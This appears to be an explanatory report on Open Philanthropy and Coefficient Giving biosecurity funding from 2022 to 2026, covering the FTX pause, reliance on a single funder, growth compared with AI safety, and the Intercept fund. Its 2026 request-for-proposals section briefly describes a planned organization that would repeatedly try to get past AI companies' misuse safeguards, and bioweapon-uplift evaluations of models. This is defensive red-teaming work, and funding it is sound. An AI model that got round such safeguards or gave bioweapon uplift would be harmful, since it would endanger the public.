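FTX collapsed in November 2022, and the Future Fund's team resigned on November 10. Within days Karnofsky announced that Open Philanthropy was pausing most new commitments to longtermist work, which is aimed at humanity's long-term future. The pause covered AI safety, biosecurity and building the effective altruism community. Open Philanthropy had no money invested in FTX. It would honor its existing commitments and could still approve urgent grants that seemed very likely to meet a higher standard.

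FTX's collapse was only one reason for raising that standard. It meant more organizations would compete for Open Philanthropy's money, but Karnofsky also cited the growth of the field and the fall in Meta's share price, which had reduced the available capital. Some tightening was therefore likely even without the collapse.

Open Philanthropy then invited applications from affected Future Fund grantees, including those in biosecurity. They could apply if promised money had not arrived, or if they wanted to set aside money they had received to return it to FTX's creditors or depositors. Open Philanthropy said it would consider the benefits of stability but otherwise judge these grantees like other applicants, and warned that it might reject a sizeable fraction.

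Karnofsky (2023) announced the end of the pause on January 30, 2023, in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*. In practice, the pause had ended about a month earlier, once staff had enough guidance on the new funding bar, so it lasted roughly seven weeks. It could have pushed grants from late 2022 into 2023, but it was too short to explain a change that lasted for years.

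### Did Open Philanthropy replace the FTX money?

None of the biosecurity grants described here demonstrably replaced FTX money. The clearest replacement was $753,162 that Open Philanthropy gave to help individual Future Fund grantees with career transitions, which it classed as community building. Organizations funded through the same call appear elsewhere in the database, so it may include biosecurity grants that replaced FTX money but aren't labeled as replacements.

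SecureBio is the most plausible case of Open Philanthropy replacing funding lost when the Future Fund collapsed. It lost a funder in 2022 and received grants from Open Philanthropy in 2023 and 2024. But SecureBio was also growing, and its work closely matched a strategy that Open Philanthropy's biosecurity staff had published before the Future Fund existed, so Open Philanthropy may have made the grants for those reasons instead. Open Philanthropy had supported the Council on Strategic Risks since at least November 2020, so later grants to it could be renewals.

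Open Philanthropy did not fill the gap in California. Its spokesman, Mike Levine, told the Los Angeles Times that it had previously supported the measure but was not doing so for 2023–2024.

The timing of large grants is a simpler explanation for the program's 2024 total of $30 million than the higher bar after FTX's collapse. That total is low only compared with later years, since the estimate for 2015–2023 averages $20 million to $28 million a year. In 2023, when the higher bar was already in place, three grants to RAND, Johns Hopkins and the Nuclear Threat Initiative alone came to about $35 million. The Johns Hopkins and Nuclear Threat Initiative grants each covered three years, so neither recipient needed a renewal in 2024. The higher bar may still have prevented smaller grants that would not appear in any record.

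In mid-2024, Open Philanthropy signaled another increase in its bar for making grants. Good Ventures said at the time that it would stop funding a few small areas but expected to keep increasing its giving in existing ones. That expectation makes a deliberate cut to biosecurity less likely, but does not rule out stricter decisions on individual grants.

### How much does the field depend on one funder?

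According to Longterm Wiki, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger, pointed in the same 2024 announcement to the risks of relying on a single funder, especially for work on global catastrophic risks. How serious this problem is depends on what counts as biosecurity.

In early 2024, a researcher under contract to Open Philanthropy spent about 40 hours estimating how much foundations spend on biosecurity each year. The researcher searched for foundations using terms such as "bioweapons" and "disease surveillance", then estimated a minimum and maximum for each. The minimums added up to $780 million and the maximums to $1.6 billion. A second calculation, which assumed that biosecurity receives about 1% of philanthropic spending on public health, gave an upper limit of $1.3 billion. The researcher settled on about $1 billion a year.

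Open Philanthropy is a minor donor on this broad definition, giving an estimated $30 million a year, compared with about $370 million from the Wellcome Trust, $330 million from the Gates Foundation and $180 million from CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccines. Most of the total goes to vaccines, treatments, surveillance and research on how pathogens cause disease.

Work aimed specifically at global catastrophic biological risks received about 4% of the money. The study lists four funders that focus on this work and give at least $1 million a year. Together they give about $43 million, 70% of it from Open Philanthropy. The researcher thought that funders connected to effective altruism probably supplied more than 80% of philanthropic money for such risks. Both of these shares depend on excluding most vaccine and surveillance work.

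Commenters found errors in the researcher's figures. One noticed that the researcher had not divided each foundation's spending among its focus areas. After the correction, catastrophic risks still received about 4% of spending. Another noted that an $88.2 billion US budget request covered five years, not one. Correcting this lowered the estimated US share of government biosecurity spending worldwide from about 90% to 25%.

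Readers also questioned the interpretation. One argued that a field with many funders should miss fewer good projects, and that vaccines and stronger health systems also reduce catastrophic risks. The researcher replied that most large funders concentrate on natural outbreaks and could all overlook the same unusual threats. Another asked why Open Philanthropy, having already given the field $191 million, still wanted to know how neglected it was when it could compare the value of further grants directly.

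Government funding is the best reason to think the dependence is less serious than it looks. The US government spent about $24 billion on biosecurity in 2023, roughly 800 times Open Philanthropy's annual giving. The researcher suspected that the government also funded most work specific to catastrophic risks. Research on vaccines, diagnostics and surveillance could probably survive the loss of one private donor, although individual projects might not.

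Policy advocates are more exposed, because governments have little reason to pay outsiders to lobby them. Several public health and medical organizations supported the California campaign, but none contributed money when its two main backers stopped giving.

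## Why did spending rise after 2024, and how does it compare with AI safety?

Biosecurity commitments more than doubled in 2025, from $30 million to $65 million, and passed $150 million in the first eight months of 2026. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving gave two main reasons for its expansion and presented both as reasons for urgency in AI.

One of them concerns only AI. Many experts now expect transformative AI sooner than they used to, perhaps within a few years. The term means AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Emily Oehlsen, the organization's president, has led its work on both AI safety and biosecurity since early 2025. She had also shortened her forecast because of rapid technical progress, AI that can write software with little help, and the revenue of the leading AI companies.

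The other reason, new donors, also applies to biosecurity. The organization expects more philanthropic money to enter its fields, and because grantees need time to hire and plan, it would rather help them grow now than wait two years. It said it was therefore expanding in all its fields, including biosecurity, global health and farm animal welfare.

The organization's other announcements also suggest that it expected to have more money to give. In March 2026 Berger, the chief executive, wrote that Good Ventures was eager to give faster and that nearly every fund had a higher budget for the year. In November, Reid (2026) cited the same expectation in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* to explain a much larger increase in global health funding. Some of the growth in biosecurity would probably have happened even if nobody had changed their mind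 about biological risks. But total giving rose by a little over 50% in 2025, while biosecurity rose by 117%, so general growth is only part of the explanation.

In April 2026, the biosecurity team argued that AI could make it easier for malicious people to develop new biological weapons, and that advanced AI systems might use biotechnology in harmful ways (Coefficient Giving, 2026). It added that well-meaning scientists could also cause a catastrophe, for example by creating mirror bacteria. The team felt that these problems were becoming more urgent and wanted to "spend more and spend faster as a result". Progress in AI therefore affects the biosecurity budget too, through its effect on biological threats.

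These statements all came later, so none of them explains 2025 very well. One grantee, Blueprint Biosecurity, may account for much of that year's $35 million increase. It probably received most of its roughly $17 million after March 2025, which would account for almost half of the increase.

### Larger grants and faster approval

Coefficient Giving also changed how it makes grants. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator, and staff have shortened investigations and removed steps that caused delays. These changes apply to both AI and biosecurity, as does the move to larger grants. More than half of all the GCR grants above $20 million it has ever made date from 2026.

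The published examples, however, are all from AI. They include $160 million for Resolution, a new research organization led by Geoffrey Irving, and $10 million for an institute that will encourage mathematicians to work on AI safety. The funder approved the institute's funding 12 days after the first conversation. Two other changes apply only to AI: a project to find founders for new AI safety organizations, and a team that plans for the possibility of transformative AI within a few years.

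Spending sped up during 2026. In March, Berger warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year, but by September it was on course to exceed $1 billion. In April, the biosecurity team expected to direct more than $100 million in 2026, and by early September it had exceeded that figure by at least $50 million. Staff worked on faster approvals that spring, which may have contributed, but budgets were also growing, and it is hard to separate the two effects.

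Outsiders cannot yet tell which biosecurity grants of 2026 were the largest. The September announcement gives amounts for four large grants, which total over $300 million and are all for AI. The organization names some biosecurity grantees but does not say how much they received in 2026. They include ProEquip, which works on stockpiling respiratory protection for essential workers, and the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which brings scientists together to address the risks of mirror life.

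### The 2026 call for biosecurity proposals

In April 2026 the biosecurity team invited anyone with a suitable project to apply. Applicants had until May 11 to describe it in no more than 500 words. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* (2026) set out four priorities:

- Reducing transmission, for example with protective equipment, air filters and disinfectant vapors
- Technical safeguards and rules for dangerous technologies, especially where AI and biology meet
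- Policy and advocacy, including work on mirror life and the screening of DNA orders
- Bringing people into the field and supporting those already in it

On AI, the team wanted to stop "terrorists, states, or AI agents" from acquiring powerful biological weapons. One of the two kinds of work that interested it most was evaluating AI models rigorously enough that a bad result would make people act. Earlier studies had measured how much language models help novices, and the team suggested testing whether the models can help experts create new dangerous pathogens.

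The other was safeguards that can detect or deter misuse. The team suggested setting up an organization that would regularly try to get past the leading AI companies' protections, as a well-funded group of attackers might. It also proposed studying how quickly open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are catching up in skills relevant to bioweapons. These models are a particular problem because a company can't withdraw them or monitor their users after release. A related question is how much of this catching up depends on distillation, in which developers train a model on a stronger one's outputs, and whether companies could make dangerous biological skills harder to copy this way.

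Other suggestions were much less technical, such as finding out whether household textiles could replace the filters in homemade air purifiers, and designing a cheap device to measure particles inside a respirator.

The lower priorities are more surprising. The team said it was much less likely to fund metagenomic sequencing for detection, germicidal ultraviolet light, rapid diagnostics or medical countermeasures that work against many pathogens. Yet detection and countermeasures are two of the four defenses in the program's strategy, and the program funded work on ultraviolet light as recently as 2025. Coefficient Giving did not explain the ranking, but it may have preferred to support these areas through established grantees. By July 2026, according to GCBR Organization Updates (2026), Blueprint Biosecurity had opened its own call for proposals on detecting unknown biological threats.

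Grants from the call probably made up only a small part of the $150 million. The team aimed to answer applicants by the end of June and expected a full investigation to take one or two months, so most of the resulting grants would have come in August at the earliest.

### Biosecurity's share beside AI safety

The organization's annual figures allow a comparison between biosecurity and its work on technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding.

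| Year | Biosecurity | AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | Combined | Biosecurity's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $30 million | $168 million | $198 million | 30 ÷ 198 = 15% |
| 2025 | $65 million | $351 million | $416 million | 65 ÷ 416 = 16% |

Both areas roughly doubled, so the balance between them hardly changed. The one-point difference means nothing, because rounding the biosecurity figures could produce it.

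These percentages are not shares of the whole GCR budget. Open Philanthropy's review of 2024 lists three separate lines of work: AI governance and policy, forecasting, and a program that trains and supports people working on catastrophic risks. The AI figures in the table probably include some of the training but may leave out policy and forecasting. If the missing lines came to, say, $100 million in 2025, biosecurity's share would fall from 16% to 13%.

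The AI safety team spent roughly $25 million on tests of what AI systems can do. Governments and companies used some of these tests to measure whether AI could help someone start a pandemic, so part of the AI budget went toward reducing a biological risk.

Biosecurity spending grew more slowly than spending on technical AI safety alone, falling from 39% of the two combined in 2024 to 29% in 2025. According to Coefficient Giving, technical AI safety grew from $46 million to $157 million over that period. Biosecurity kept pace with the wider AI category only because the rest of that category, security and fieldbuilding, grew more slowly, from about $122 million to $194 million.

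The available figures for 2026 are not enough to calculate a share, because the $150 million for biosecurity covers about eight months, while the $1 billion for AI is a projection for the full year. If AI came to exactly $1 billion, biosecurity would need to reach about $185 million by the end of December to keep its 2025 ratio to AI. That is at most $35 million more in the last four months, well below the average pace of the first eight. But AI commitments came to $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025, so the final AI total could be much higher than $1 billion.

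Biosecurity seems to have had a larger share in earlier years. By spring 2024, the cumulative totals were reportedly more than $200 million for biosecurity and more than $370 million for AI, which would put biosecurity at about 35% of the combined amount. The AI total is less well documented and may not have included the same kinds of fieldbuilding as the newer figures, so some of the apparent fall from 35% to 15% could come from a change of categories.

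Biosecurity is a small share of the organization's giving. It received $65 million in 2025, at most 6.5% of the more than $1 billion the organization directed that year, up from between 4% and 5% in 2024. In 2026 the organization committed $1 billion to the charities that GiveWell recommends, over six times as much as biosecurity had received by September.

### Why does AI receive more?

The organization's documents discuss staff, available projects and risk, but do not say how much each contributes to the gap between AI and biosecurity.

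Staff time limits both areas, and in September 2026 the organization called it the main obstacle to having more impact. Open Philanthropy said its spending on technical AI safety in 2024 had been "too slow", partly because it had struggled to hire senior people and partly because earlier grants had disappointed it. AI already received over five times as much as biosecurity at that point, so the shortage of AI staff kept the gap smaller than it might have been.

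The supply of projects is probably a more important reason. In early 2025 the organization concluded that technical AI safety no longer lacked promising research directions and mainly needed money and people. It invited proposals and made more than 200 grants in the area that year. AI safety research is also expensive, because it needs computing power and competes for staff with companies that pay some researchers millions of dollars a year.

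Biosecurity has far fewer people to fund than AI safety. Renaissance Philanthropy, which runs a program to develop biosecurity proposals with support from Coefficient Giving, cites a count of fewer than 200 people worldwide working full-time on catastrophic risks from engineered pathogens. MATS, a single AI safety training program, takes several groups of around 100 people a year and reports that over 80% of its alumni now work in the field full-time.

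If the count of 200 is right, the $150 million committed by September 2026 comes to at least $750,000 for each person in biosecurity. This suggests that the field may find it hard to grow as fast as its budget, although much of the money can pay for equipment, laboratory work and new staff. Renaissance Philanthropy sees no shortage of good ideas, and the biosecurity team said in April that people with exciting proposals are often too slow to ask for money.

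The organization clearly regards AI as especially urgent, but it also says that some of the biggest dangers to humanity may be biological. These documents contain no estimate of how likely each kind of catastrophe is, and the budgets are not a substitute for one. Berger writes that the organization has traditionally tried to equalize marginal returns, which means moving money between areas until an extra dollar does about as much good in each. Under that method, an area where the risk is very serious can still get a small budget because its best projects are few or cheap, as when a biosecurity project buys respirators, which cost much less than a large AI experiment.

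### Investments in companies

Coefficient Giving also invests in for-profit companies, as it did with Sherlock Biosciences and Icosavax under its former name. On October 22, 2026, it announced a new standard practice for such investments in AI and biosecurity. It will immediately donate any shares it receives, or rights to future shares, to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that provides mosquito nets. If a company succeeds, the profit will pay for malaria prevention. The organization may choose other recipients later.

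The donations are mainly meant to avoid conflicts of interest. According to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026), they keep Coefficient Giving's AI policy work credibly independent, since by default neither Coefficient Giving nor Good Ventures will have a financial interest in the companies. The same concern applies to biosecurity. For example, the 2026 call for proposals invited advocacy for government stockpiles of respirators, and a funder that owned part of a respirator company could profit from that advocacy.

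The charity does not expect cash from the shares for some time. Under this policy, an investment costs the biosecurity program as much as a grant of the same size, because the program never receives any of the profit. That would be a good reason to count investments as commitments. Open Philanthropy published an entry for its Icosavax investment, but Coefficient Giving has not said whether the recent annual figures include investments. It describes the figures as "biosecurity grantmaking", which would exclude investments if taken literally.

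### The Intercept fund

Intercept, a $500 million philanthropic fund launched in June 2026, aims to make colds, flu and other respiratory infections rare. Intercept's *Ending respiratory infections* describes two kinds of products the fund wants to develop: drugs or vaccines that protect against many respiratory viruses at once, and technologies that clean indoor air, such as filters and far-UVC. The fund will buy shares in companies whose products are already in clinical trials, and mostly give grants for earlier research.

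The fund combines drugs and air cleaning because neither is likely to be enough alone. If each person infected with a virus would pass it to three others when nobody had any protection, at least two-thirds of those infections must be prevented for the virus to die out. Intercept wants a drug that prevents at least 75% of infections with symptoms and that about 60% of people would take. If the drug also reduced transmission by 75% among the people who took it, it would prevent 45% of infections, and each case would still lead to 1.65 others. If air cleaning then removed 75% of the risk in half of the places where people infect each other, that number would fall to about 1.03, almost low enough for the virus to die out. Most seasonal respiratory viruses spread less easily than this one, so the targets look reasonable if enough people take the drug and enough buildings have air cleaning.

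Coefficient Giving supports Intercept but is not one of its anchor funders, which include Stripe, Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and Bill Gates. Neither organization has published how much Coefficient Giving contributed. The money could have come from its biosecurity program, since better air and broad protection would also help against a pandemic, or equally from its science and global health work, since Intercept mainly targets everyday illness. Jacob Trefethen, who was a program director on the global health side in early 2025, attended the scientific meeting that preceded the fund.

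If the biosecurity program did pay the contribution, and committed the money by early September, the $150 million may already include it, so adding it could count it twice.
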